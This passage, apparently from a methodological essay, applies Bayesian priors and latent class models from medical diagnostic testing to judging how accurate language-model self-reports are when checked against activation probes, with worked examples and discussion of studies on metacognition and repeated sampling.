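Even when a model is unidentifiable, the sampler will always produce an answer if the priors are proper distributions, but for some quantities the posterior is identical to the prior. Poirier therefore warns that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", whereas the statistician Dennis Lindley, quoted by San Martin and Gonzalez (2010), said that unidentifiability "causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach". *How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference?* (2014) gives the simplest case of a posterior that matches the prior, in which a parameter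 has a Beta(2, 2) prior, the data contain no information about it, and its posterior is also Beta(2, 2).

The prior's influence is harder to see with two tests. Gustafson (2005), in *On Model Expansion, Model Contraction, Identifiability and Prior Information*, rewrites the five unknowns as three proportions that the data can determine, plus the prevalence and one test's sensitivity. Once the three proportions are known, the distribution of the other two quantities is the one the prior implies given those proportions. The data still help by ruling out every combination of values that couldn't have produced the proportions. Gustafson calls the set of remaining combinations the identification region in *Bayesian inference in partially identified models*. A larger sample locates the region's edges more precisely, but the relative plausibility of the combinations inside it always comes from the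 prior.

The analysis barely changes the interval for serology's specificity. The sample may be too small to narrow it, since only about 39 of the refugees were probably uninfected, too few to reveal much about specificity. Rerunning the analysis with the same proportions and an enormous imaginary sample would show whether more data could help, because any uncertainty that remained would come from the prior. Johnson and Hanson do this for a single test, with 100,000 imaginary subjects, in a comment published with Gustafson's 2005 paper.

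Researchers can also change the priors to see how the estimates change. When Joseph and colleagues widened every prior range by 10 percentage points, the interval for prevalence went from 0.52–0.91 to 0.41–0.91. Dendukuri and Joseph tried a larger change, in a model that also allows the tests to have correlated errors, as they might if heavy infections are easier for both to detect. The interval for prevalence was 0.53–0.99 with a pessimistic range of 0.35–0.70 for serology's specificity, and 0.76–0.99 with an optimistic range of 0.70–1.

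A poor prior can badly distort estimates without leaving any sign in the results. Gustafson simulated 200 studies of 2,000 people each, with a true prevalence of 15%. The two tests had sensitivities of 0.95 and 0.90 and specificities of 0.65 and 0.85. The prior treated both tests as good but imperfect, with each sensitivity and specificity probably between 0.66 and 0.96. The 80% intervals for prevalence contained the true value in only 4% of the studies. Another prior, with a range of 0.74–1, raised this to 91%, even though it made the true specificity of 0.65 less plausible.

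Rough priors did better in a different simulation, where prevalence averaged 30%. The typical error in the estimated prevalence was 0.019 with one population and the 0.66–0.96 prior. The error was 0.064 when Gustafson split the same number of people into two populations, whose prevalences differed by 7 percentage points, and used flat priors. Using the 0.66–0.96 prior with the two populations reduced the error to 0.021, so the prior mattered far more than the second population.

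### Priors for a probe and for a report

The same method works for one set of prompts, with a self-report and a probe as the two tests. Ling, Pai and colleagues (2014) note in *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* that the method needs informative priors on at least two of the five unknowns. The probe's sensitivity and specificity are the obvious candidates, because researchers can measure them on held-out questions with known answers.

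If a probe gives 5 false alarms on 100 such questions, Beta(95, 5) is a reasonable prior for its specificity on similar questions, with a 95% interval of 0.90–0.98. This prior is too narrow for a different kind of question. Ling and colleagues took their priors for the tuberculin skin test from a meta-analysis, and the range for its specificity was 96–99% for health workers in India but 55–65% for those in Portugal. The Portuguese range was lower because many of the workers had received the BCG vaccine after infancy, which causes more false positives. Someone who used the Indian range in Portugal would have mistaken most of those false positives for infections.

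A researcher can give the held-out results less weight. Beta(9.5, 0.5) has the same mean as Beta(95, 5) but counts as only 10 questions, and its interval runs from 0.76 to almost 1. If the probe has been tested on several data sets, the variation in its accuracy is a better guide to how wide the prior should be. Ling and colleagues repeated their analysis with a prior wide enough to cover the confidence interval of every study in the meta-analysis. A prior made this way would be very wide for a deception probe like the one that Natarajan and colleagues tested on ten data sets.

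Widening the prior may not be enough, because the skin test's specificity in Portugal was lower as well as less certain. If the new prompts contain role-play or other material that tends to set off the probe, the researcher should also lower the prior's mean.

It is much harder to justify an informative prior on the report's accuracy. Someone who thinks training has taught a model to deny a state will expect the report to have low sensitivity, while someone who thinks the model can examine itself will expect high sensitivity. Results on states that researchers can check may not carry over to the one in dispute. A researcher who uses an informative prior is therefore assuming part of what the study is supposed to find out.

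### A sceptic and a believer

Suppose that a report and a probe give these counts in 1,000 trials (the numbers are invented):

| | P = 1 | P = 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 1 | 162 | 18 | 180 |
| R = 0 | 258 | 562 | 820 |
| Total | 420 | 580 | 1,000 |

A sceptic and a believer agree that the two measures err independently and that the model never reports the state when it is absent, but they disagree about how often the model reports the state when it is present. Under their shared assumptions, the state is present in all 180 trials with a positive report. The probe is positive in 162 of those trials, so its sensitivity must be about 0.90. The report sensitivity could be anything from about 0.39 to 1, because every value in that range fits the counts exactly for some prevalence and probe specificity.

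To keep the arithmetic short, suppose both people consider only the values in the table below. They think the three prevalences are equally likely, and they share a prior for the probe's specificity, which they took from held-out questions and then discounted.

| Report's sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Probe's specificity | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
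| Shared prior for that specificity | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Sceptic's prior for the report | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Believer's prior for the report | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Sceptic's posterior | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| Believer's posterior | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Each column is a complete explanation of the counts. Combinations that mix values from different columns fit so badly that we can ignore them. The three columns fit equally well, so their likelihoods cancel and their relative probabilities depend only on the priors. The sceptic multiplies the two priors in each column, which gives 0.02, 0.09 and 0.30, and divides each product by their total, 0.41. The sceptic's posterior mean for the report's sensitivity is then 0.50, and the believer's is 0.71.

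Even 100,000 trials in the same proportions would leave both posteriors unchanged, so the believer and the sceptic would still disagree. Better evidence about the probe would bring them closer to agreement. If more labelled questions of a relevant kind changed their shared prior to 0.02, 0.08 and 0.90, the believer would give the lowest sensitivity a probability of 0.71 and the sceptic 0.95.

Someone with no view about the report might give its three sensitivities equal prior weight. Their posterior weights would then be 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50, the same as the prior weights for the probe's specificity. The weights in the estimate of the report's accuracy would therefore come entirely from beliefs about the probe, even though the estimate would look like a finding about self-reports.

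### Opinion with decimals

A critic could object that results like these are just opinions stated with numerical precision. Dendukuri and Joseph partly concede this, writing that any extrapolation from the posterior to the truth "involves a leap of faith".

But treating the probe as perfect is also a prior, and an extreme one. Joseph and colleagues point out that fixing an error rate amounts to a "degenerate" prior, which puts all the probability on a single value. In the example, treating the probe as the truth would give the report a sensitivity of 162/420, or 0.39. This is lower than the sceptic's estimate, even though the comparison appears to assume nothing about self-reports.

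Fixing the error rates at more realistic values avoids that extreme but still hides uncertainty. When Joseph and colleagues fixed serology's sensitivity at 80% and its specificity at 70%, serology alone gave an interval of 78–99% for prevalence. When they used the experts' ranges instead of fixed values, the interval was 23–99%.

None of this makes a particular prior correct. In another comment on Gustafson's 2005 paper, Joseph recommends reporting results for a range of priors, from pessimistic to optimistic. If readers need a single result, Gustafson would average the priors and run the analysis once, rather than average the posteriors. For the sceptic and the believer, averaging the priors gives an expected sensitivity of 0.58 instead of 0.61. The sceptic's prior gets more weight because it made the observed counts more probable.

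Readers can also supply their own priors if the researchers publish all four counts and not just the rate of agreement. Ausvet's online calculator takes the four counts and a beta prior for each unknown, then runs the Gibbs sampler on the assumption that the two tests err independently.

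## Predicting labels made from a model's own activations

Hui and Walter's method and the simpler Bayesian calculations assume that a self-report and a probe err independently given the target state. But the self-report and the probe both depend on the text the model has read, so a misleading text can make both wrong. Experiments in which models predict labels made from their own activations show how much the text alone can explain.

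*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) bases its experiment on neurofeedback, a technique in which people watch a live reading of their own brain activity and learn to change it. The researchers gave a model sentences with scores calculated from its own activations, then tested whether it could predict the score of a new sentence.

### How the labels are made

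The sentences come from ETHICS, a data set of short first-person descriptions of acts, some morally acceptable and some not. Li and colleagues chose a layer of the model and a direction in its activations, which they call the target axis. They averaged the activations over all the tokens in a sentence and calculated

a = w · h

where h is the list of averages and w the list of weights that defines the axis. A sentence gets the label 1 if its value of a is at or above the median, and 0 if it is below.

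One axis came from a logistic regression that predicts whether the act is acceptable, so its labels largely follow the moral content of the sentences. The other axes came from principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then repeats the search among directions at right angles to those already found. Most of these axes have no obvious meaning.

The prompt told the model that each label scored the activation of its "brain" as it spoke the sentence, and asked it to work out how the score was calculated. The examples looked like a conversation in which the user repeatedly asked the model to say something and the model replied with a sentence and its score. Li and colleagues then added a sentence without a score and recorded whether the model assigned a higher probability to 1 or to 0. The model's weights stayed fixed, so it could learn the task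 only from the examples.

Llama-3.1-8B became more accurate with more examples. It did best on the moral axis and better on early principal components than on later ones. Li and colleagues concluded that models can monitor some of their activations, within a "metacognitive space" that has far fewer dimensions than the activations. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey from July 2026, gives the same interpretation.

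If S means only that a sentence is above the median on the chosen axis, the probe can't be wrong, because it defines S. The report's accuracy is therefore known, but how the model achieved it is not. Li and colleagues compared the model with a logistic regression that had full access to the activations, and the regression did much better. They did not compare the model with a predictor that used only the text.

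### What the text alone predicts

Singh and colleagues made that comparison. On the moral axis, a model could succeed by noticing that descriptions of wrongdoing usually get one label and descriptions of acceptable acts the other. A person reading the same prompt could do this too. Li and colleagues knew that the two sets of labels were correlated, and they don't claim that their task reveals abilities beyond ordinary learning from examples.

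Singh and colleagues removed the correlation by shuffling the moral labels before fitting the logistic regression. The regression still produces a direction in the model's activations, and every sentence still has a label, but the labels no longer follow the moral content. Accuracy dropped from well above chance to near the majority-class baseline, the score for always giving the more common label. The same happened with Llama-3.1-70B and with a Qwen model whose longer context left room for more sentences.

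This drop shows that the original result depended on labels that follow meaning. It is weaker evidence that the model can't monitor anything, because a model that could monitor its moral judgements but not arbitrary directions would also fail the test with shuffled labels. An axis fitted to shuffled labels may also account for little of the variation in the activations, and Li and colleagues had already found that models report such axes poorly.

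The control for the principal components is more direct. Before its first layer, a language model looks up a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Singh and colleagues averaged the embeddings of each sentence, which discards word order, and trained a linear classifier to predict the labels from these averages. They did this for the first principal component at every layer and report similar results for other components. With 100 to 400 training examples, the classifier was at least as accurate as the model given the same number of examples. It had no access to anything the model computed from the sentence, so reaching this accuracy doesn't require access to the model's internal states.

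### Labels for competing beliefs

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, used labels that are harder to guess from the wording. They gave the model factual questions, each with a false answer, such as a claim that the capital of France is New York, and let it reason before it answered. They measured how strongly "Paris" and "New York" were present in its activations as it reasoned.

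To do this, they copied a hidden state, the list of activations at one token and layer, into a separate run of the same model. It replaced the activations for "x" in the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and the model continued writing. If the continuation mentioned Paris, the hidden state counted as containing Paris. An answer's Belief Dominance is the share of hidden states that contain it.

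Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues sorted these values into low, middle and high, and gave the model 30 labelled questions, ten from each group. They then asked it to predict the labels of at least 810 others. On factual questions, Llama-3 70B and Gemma-3 27B scored 0.42 to 0.54, compared with 0.33 for random guessing. On sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, Gemma scored 0.39 to 0.43 and Llama was barely above chance.

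Singh and colleagues reanalysed the factual questions with classifiers that took only the embeddings of two names. One version used the subject and the false answer (France and New York), and the other used the true and false answers (Paris and New York). Neither received any other information from the prompt, such as whether the false claim was attributed to an encyclopedia or an anonymous post. The table gives the share of labels predicted correctly.

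| | Llama, true answer | Llama, false answer | Gemma, true answer | Gemma, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, original mix of labels | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Model, labels equally common | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Subject and false answer, labels equally common | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| True and false answers, labels equally common | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

The model's best score falls from 0.54 to 0.39 when the three labels are equally common in the test set, so the uneven mix of labels accounted for much of the higher score. The classifiers outscore the models in every column. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers pick up simple properties such as how common a name is, since models recall facts about common names more reliably.

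The classifiers learned from 450 questions and the models from 30, so a classifier might not have outscored the models with the same examples. But the table does show that the names alone contain enough information to reach the models' scores.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had also tried to rule out superficial cues by injecting a hidden state that encoded the false answer while leaving the text of the question unchanged. On factual questions, Gemma then labelled the false answer's dominance "high" 47% of the time, up from 17%. They argue that a model relying on patterns in the text would not have changed its predictions.

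Singh and colleagues reply that the model may calculate its prediction from its representations of the names. Injecting "New York" changes those representations, so it would change the prediction even if the model were only guessing from names. The timing of the experiment supports them. The labels describe activations from an earlier run in which the model reasoned to an answer, but in the prediction task the model is given only the question and does no such reasoning. It therefore can't read the earlier state directly and has to predict it from the question.

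### Conditional covariance

When researchers compare a report with a probe that doesn't define the target state, the two measures' shared reliance on the text can make their errors correlated. Suppose S is whether the model is in a negative state, and both measures respond to sad words. If a cheerful message puts the model in a negative state, both measures will tend to miss it, and if a sad message doesn't, both will tend to give a false alarm.

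Subtil and colleagues measure this tendency with the conditional covariance, a term they add to the probability of two positive results. It equals c(1) for trials in which the state is present and c(0) when it is absent.

The sensitivities and specificities stay the same whatever the covariance is, so any probability added to one cell of the table has to come out of another. The covariance is added where the two measures agree and subtracted where they disagree:

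| Report and probe | If the state is present | If the state is absent |
|---|---|---|
| R = 1, P = 1 | Se(R) × Se(P) + c(1) | (1 − Sp(R)) × (1 − Sp(P)) + c(0) |
| R = 1, P = 0 | Se(R) × (1 − Se(P)) − c(1) | (1 − Sp(R)) × Sp(P) − c(0) |
| R = 0, P = 1 | (1 − Se(R)) × Se(P) − c(1) | Sp(R) × (1 − Sp(P)) − c(0) |
| R = 0, P = 0 | (1 − Se(R)) × (1 − Se(P)) + c(1) | Sp(R) × Sp(P) + c(0) |

*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) gives the upper limit of c(1) as the smaller of the two sensitivities minus their product. Two measures that each have a sensitivity of 0.80 can therefore have a covariance of at most 0.80 − 0.64 = 0.16, which they reach when they miss exactly the same cases.

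### An exact fit with dependent errors

Suppose the report and the probe each have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80, and c(1) and c(0) are both 0.08, half the maximum. When the state is present, both measures detect it with probability 0.64 + 0.08 = 0.72, and both miss it with probability 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12. The probe therefore misses 60% of the cases that the report misses, compared with 20% if their errors were independent. When the state is absent, both measures are positive with probability 0.12 and both are negative with probability 0.72.

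A researcher uses both measures on two sets of prompts. The state is present in 20% of trials in set A and 80% in set B. In set B, the share of trials in which both are positive is 0.8 × 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.60, and the other cells follow in the same way:

| | Both positive | Report only | Probe only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Set B | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

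The researcher now fits Hui and Walter's model, which assumes independence. Each measure's positive rate rises from 0.32 to 0.68, so d × J = 0.36, where d is the difference in prevalence and J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The share of trials in which both are positive exceeds the product of the positive rates by 0.1376 in both sets. Under independence, this excess equals π(1 − π) × J². It is the same in both sets, so the two estimated prevalences must add up to 1, which makes π(1 − π) equal to (1 − d²)/4. Therefore

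J² = 4 × 0.1376 + 0.36² = 0.68

and J is 0.825. The model gives both measures a sensitivity and specificity of 0.91, with prevalences of 0.28 and 0.72. These values reproduce all eight cells exactly.

The true error rate is 20%, but the estimate is 9%. Scoring the report directly against the probe would have come closer, with a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.88 in set A, and a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.75 in set B. The latent class model corrects for errors that make the measures disagree, but errors that make them agree are the larger problem here.

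A third set of prompts would not expose the problem either, although it would give the researcher spare proportions for testing the fit. If the state were present in half of the third set's trials, the cells would be 0.42, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.42. The independence model fits these exactly, with the same error rates and a prevalence of 0.50. It will fit any number of further sets as long as the true error rates and covariances stay the same.

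### What the tests have in common

The estimate of 0.91 may correctly describe how well the measures detect something other than the target state. Suppose that both measures respond only to a cue in the text, such as sad wording. The cue matches the state in about 86% of trials, and each measure detects the cue with a sensitivity and specificity of about 0.91. If their errors in detecting the cue are independent, they will produce the cells above, and each will have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 for the state. The estimated prevalences of 0.28 and 0.72 are then the true frequencies of the cue in the two sets.

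So the latent class model has correctly estimated how well both measures detect sad wording, but the researcher has mislabelled the result "accuracy for a negative state". Moving the cut-offs, the check that Marquetoux and colleagues used, wouldn't reveal the mistake if both measures respond only to sad wording, because the model's assumptions all hold for that wording.

Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, make this kind of objection to the method in medicine. A latent class analysis estimates how well tests detect a disease without anyone having to define the disease, so it is unclear what the estimates are estimates of. They also derive formulas for three tests that show where the estimates come from. In the notation used here, the sensitivity of the first test is

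Se(1) = p(1) + √[(Cov(1,2) × Cov(1,3) / Cov(2,3)) × (1 − π)/π]

where p(1) is the share of people positive on that test. Cov(1,2) is the amount by which the share positive on tests 1 and 2 exceeds the product of their positive rates, among all the people tested. A test that agrees with the others no more than chance would predict gets a sensitivity of p(1), which is the value for a useless test. Agreement raises the estimate because the model attributes all of it to the latent class. If tests 1 and 2 share errors, Cov(1,2) rises and both tests look better than they are.

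Pepe and Janes tried the method on three hearing tests of 666 subjects for whom they also had a gold standard. They fitted the model without the gold standard and then compared the results:

| | Latent class estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of hearing impairment | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Sensitivity of the three tests | 0.84, 0.76, 0.90 | 0.66, 0.63, 0.75 |
| Specificity of the three tests | 0.87, 0.87, 0.69 | 0.60, 0.64, 0.46 |

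All six accuracy estimates are too high. The model gave the 207 subjects who were positive on every test a 99% probability of impairment, but only 63% of them were impaired. It gave the 162 who were negative on every test a 1% probability, but 23% of them were impaired. With three tests in one population, estimating the model's parameters uses all the independent proportions in the data and leaves none for testing the fit, so there was no way to detect from these data that the tests shared errors.

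The same could happen with emotion probes if they respond to the feelings of any character in a text. Such a probe would give a high reading for a story about a grieving widow, and the model may well describe its own mood as low after reading the story, so the latent class would be the mood of the text.

### Whether modelling the dependence solves the problem

Latent class models don't have to assume independence, because statisticians have developed versions that include the covariances as unknowns. But adding c(1) and c(0) raises the number of unknowns from six to eight, and a report and a probe on two sets of prompts give only six free proportions. Using more sets of prompts doesn't help, because the example above has two explanations, one with dependence and one without, that fit every set equally well. The researcher needs either more measures or outside information about the covariances.

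With more measures, one could fit the independence model first and look for pairs of tests that it fits poorly. Okkaoglu and colleagues tested this approach on 504,000 simulated data sets, each with four tests. Only the first two tests had dependent errors, and only when the disease was present. The independence model overestimated the sensitivity of those two tests by a median of 0.094, and by as much as 0.40 in some settings. It also underestimated the specificity of the other two.

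The usual checks rarely found the cause. One check compares the observed correlation between each pair of tests with the correlation that the fitted model predicts. It flagged the first two tests in 12% of the data sets and the third and fourth, whose errors were independent, in 65%. This was probably because the model's estimate of the disease partly reflected whatever the first two tests shared, which left the agreement between the other two unexplained. If a report and a probe both follow the text, the same check could lead someone to distrust two better measures used alongside them.

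Pepe and Janes wrote in 2005 that nobody can endorse the results of latent class analysis as scientific. In the published version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), they more mildly ask researchers to justify their assumptions about dependence from a clear clinical definition of the disease and from knowledge of how the tests work. For a language model, that would mean defining the target state separately from the mood or topic of the text, and finding out which features of the text affect the report and the probe.

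### What an input-only predictor can fix

An input-only predictor, like Singh and colleagues' classifiers, is one way to measure how well someone could predict a probe's labels from the text without access to the model's state. If a model's reports agree with the probe 75% of the time and a simple text classifier agrees with it equally often, the reports' agreement is no evidence that they depend on anything beyond the text.

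The predictor can also help locate shared errors. In the example with the sad wording, a researcher who could identify the cue would look separately at trials with and without it. Among trials with the cue, each measure is positive 91% of the time and both are positive 83% of the time, as expected if the two were independent. All of the agreement beyond chance therefore came from the cue. If some of that agreement had remained after separating the trials, the measures would have had something else in common, which might be the target state or another feature of the text.

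The reverse inference is less safe because the text may cause the state. A sad story might put a model into a negative state that it then reports accurately. Separating the trials by the story's wording would also remove most of the variation in the state, so the agreement would disappear even though the report depended on the state. An input-only predictor can't distinguish this case from one in which the text affects the report directly.

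A model whose reports beat an input-only predictor isn't necessarily reading its own state either. Without steering, the text up to a given token determines the model's activations there, so a copy of the model could perfectly predict any label made from them using the text alone. A model that beats a classifier of averaged embeddings might only be making better use of word order. Singh and colleagues' result is informative because their classifiers do as well as the models despite being so crude. But equal accuracy doesn't prove that a model uses the same cues as a classifier, and Singh and colleagues say their results don't rule out a better version of these experiments.

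Comparing reports with an input-only predictor also doesn't correct for a probe that relies on the text. Take the probe from the example, which has an accuracy of 0.80 for the state, and a predictor that identifies the sad wording perfectly. The predictor agrees with the probe in 91% of trials. Suppose a different report tracks the state with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, and its errors are independent of the probe's. It agrees with the probe in only 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of trials. The predictor therefore appears much more accurate than the report when both are scored against the probe, although it matches the state in only 86% of trials and the report does so in 90%.

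In a stronger design, experimenters vary the state in a way that the text doesn't reveal, either by injecting a concept into the activations or by training. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues as the most carefully controlled positive result of this kind. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 imaginary people, such as which condo to buy. For each person, they drew random weights for five attributes of the options. The training data contained examples of the resulting choices but never the weights.

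When asked in a separate conversation how heavily they weighed each attribute, the models gave answers that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights implied by their choices. Models without the training couldn't guess these weights (the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01), so common sense about what people want doesn't explain the result. The reference weights come from the models' choices, so they don't depend on a probe that might respond to a text's mood or topic. The reports could still come from a stored fact about the preferences instead of from monitoring a decision as it happens.

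## Repeated answers from one model treated as separate tests

With only a self-report and a probe, a latent class model needs a second population or a third measure. A researcher could get a third measure by asking the question again, rewording it, or training another probe. Three measures on one set of prompts can be enough if their errors are independent.

An extreme case shows what can go wrong if they aren't. Suppose the target state is present in half of all trials. Whether or not it is present, the report is right 90% of the time and the probe is right 75% of the time, and the two err independently. The researcher then adds either a second probe that always matches the first or a second self-report that always repeats the first. The table gives each measure's sensitivity, which here equals its specificity.

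| | True value | Estimate with a second probe | Estimate with a second report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Probe | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

Two measures that make independent errors will sometimes disagree. Because duplicates never disagree, the latent class model can fit the data only by treating whichever measure the researcher duplicated as an error-free reference standard.

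### How much ten answers are worth

In practice, a model's repeated answers can differ because language models generate text partly at random. Zhang and Martinez (2025) measured how similar repeated answers are in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*. They asked seven open-weight models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, whether a candidate answer to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer. They used 250 items and three prompts, one of which withheld the reference answer, and collected ten judgments per item from each model under each prompt. Human annotators had labelled every item, so the true state was known.

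Repeated answers are correlated given the true state because some items are harder than others. Suppose "yes" is the correct answer to every item in a group, and a model says "yes" with probability 0.9 on half of them and 0.5 on the other half. Its sensitivity is 0.70. If two answers to the same item were independent given the true state, both would be "yes" with probability 0.49. The actual probability is the average of 0.9² and 0.5², which is 0.53. Dividing the difference of 0.04 by 0.70 × 0.30 gives a correlation of 0.19.

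*Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (Khalaf, Vithana and colleagues, 2026) treats repeated queries as independent because each one uses fresh randomness. This doesn't contradict Zhang and Martinez. The answers are independent given the exact prompt, but a latent class model conditions only on the true state. Given only the true state, answers to the same prompt are not independent, because they share that prompt's probability of "yes".

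Statisticians call this correlation the intraclass correlation, ρ. For estimating an average, N answers are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent answers. However large N becomes, this never exceeds 1/ρ. On the 150 items in which half of the candidate answers were correct, Zhang and Martinez found correlations from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten answers were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The table gives three of the seven models under the standard prompt. The values for other numbers of answers come from the formula.

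| Model | ρ | 3 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.81 | 1.89 | 1.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.72 | 1.23 | 1.34 | 1.37 | 1.39 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.89 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.13 |

Under another prompt, the models also rated each item's difficulty. These ratings explained at most 35% of the extra variation, so they don't account for most of the correlation.

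Repeating a prompt can add even less information to a self-report. If a model answers with one token and the researcher records the probability of "Yes", as Kaiser and Enderby did, sampling more answers to the same prompt only estimates the probability already recorded.

### The beta-binomial model

The usual latent class model for repeated answers assumes that all items with the same true state are equally likely to get a "yes". The number of "yes" answers then follows a mixture of two binomial distributions.

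Zhang and Martinez instead let each item have its own probability of a "yes", drawn from a beta distribution. The distribution's mean is the sensitivity if the state is present and one minus the specificity if it is absent. One extra parameter, ρ, controls the spread around both means. At ρ = 0, all items with the same state have the same probability, as in the usual statistical model. As ρ approaches 1, nearly every item has a probability close to 0 or 1, so the language model gives the same answer to an item each time, even when that answer is wrong.

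Estimating ρ takes more answers. With N answers per item, the count of positive answers gives N free proportions, and the unknowns are the prevalence, sensitivity, specificity and ρ. Four answers might seem enough, but Zhang and Martinez found two sets of values that predict exactly the same counts:

| | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.95 |
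| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| ρ | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Under both explanations, about 43% of items get four positive answers and 37% get none. A fifth answer distinguishes the two. Zhang and Martinez prove that five or more answers identify the unknowns for almost all values, as long as ρ is below 1 and the classifier does better than chance.

They then fitted both models without the human labels and checked the results against those labels. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the value calculated from the labels, across 21 combinations of language model and prompt on the 150 items.

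| | Independence assumed | Beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 62% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 90% |
| False negative rate | 24% | 100% |
| Average width of interval for false positive rate | 0.04 | 0.53 |

The independence model underestimated the sum of the two error rates by a median of 0.31. It did so in every combination, including all 21 on a harder set of 100 items. For most items, all or nearly all of the ten answers were identical, a pattern the independence model can fit only with very low error rates.

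The beta-binomial intervals reflect the uncertainty better, but an interval that covers half of the possible range is of little use to a researcher. The estimates can also remain biased. In simulations with 250 items, ten answers each and a true total error rate of 0.25, the beta-binomial estimate was too low by 0.10 when ρ was 0.75 and by 0.19 when ρ was 0.90. Several of the language models had correlations in that range.

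### Why a weak report can't be rescued by repetition

How well the beta-binomial model recovers each item's true state depends almost entirely on Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). Across all 42 combinations, the rank correlation between J and the AUROC for individual items was 0.96.

| Youden's J | Combinations | AUROC | Average error in prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 14 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
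| 0.2 to 0.5 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 13 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Above 0.8 | 10 | 0.96 | 0.03 |

J is the probability of a positive answer when the state is present minus the probability of one when it is absent. If J is close to zero, any given number of positive answers is almost as likely whether the state is present or absent. In seven of the combinations, J was zero or negative, and the fitted model ranked the items worse than chance.

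Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' question about injected concepts had a J of about 0.001 on its own and about 0.39 after they added the explanatory document. Repeating the question without the document would therefore achieve almost nothing. Rewording a question can make the report much more accurate, but that does not make it an independent second measure, because the answers to both wordings can still reflect whatever the model has learned to say about itself.

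Zhang and Martinez calculated J from the human labels. A researcher studying an unobserved state can't do this, so they can't tell which row of the table applies.

### How medicine models dependent tests

The beta-binomial model is for repeats of one test. For several different tests, statisticians usually model the dependence between them with covariances, a random effect or log-linear interactions.

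A researcher can add a conditional covariance, as defined in the previous section, for pairs of tests that share a mechanism. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, describe an example with four tests for visceral leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease. Two tests respond to the patient's antibodies and two to the parasite, so the model has one covariance for each of these pairs in infected people. With four tests in one population, an independence model leaves six spare proportions, but there are twelve possible covariances, one per pair in each class. The researcher can't include them all and has to use knowledge of the tests to choose which ones to include.

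A random effect gives every person a hidden score in addition to their disease status, such as how severe the infection is. In the version that Keddie and colleagues used, the sensitivity of test j for person i is

Se(i, j) = σ(α(j) + β × s(i))

where s(i) is the person's score, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and σ is the same function as in a logistic regression probe. If a test detects 65% of infections at the average score and β is 1, it detects 83% at a score of 1 and 41% at a score of −1. Every test that shares the score becomes more sensitive for the same people, so they tend to miss the same cases. For a language model, the score could stand for how strong the target state is.

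A single score can't represent two separate groups of dependent tests, like those for leishmaniasis. In simulations by Cerullo and colleagues, the random-effect model sometimes did worse than a model that assumed independence when some pairs of tests were much more strongly correlated than others. A model that estimates a separate correlation for each pair did better overall.

Within each class, a log-linear model gives every possible pattern of results a relative weight. The weight starts at 1 and is multiplied by a factor for each positive test and by another, the interaction, for each chosen pair in which both tests are positive. Dividing each weight by the total gives the pattern's probability. For example, if a report and a probe each have a factor of 1 and their interaction is 4, the weight is 4 when both are positive and 1 for each of the other three patterns. Both measures then have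 a sensitivity of 5/7, or 71%, and they are positive together 57% of the time, compared with 51% if they were independent.

Log-linear models always give valid probabilities, whereas models that use covariances must limit them to keep every cell between 0 and 1. Log-linear models are also fast to fit. On one simulated data set, Okkaoglu and colleagues fitted a log-linear model in 1.3 seconds and a random-effect model in almost 51 minutes.

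### What the simulations found

Keddie and colleagues simulated 1,000 studies of 500 people who each had four similar blood tests and a bacterial culture. The four blood tests tended to miss the same infections, while the culture erred independently. When the fitted model assumed independence, its 95% interval for the culture's specificity contained the true value in only 8.3% of studies, compared with 96.9% for a model that specified the dependence correctly.

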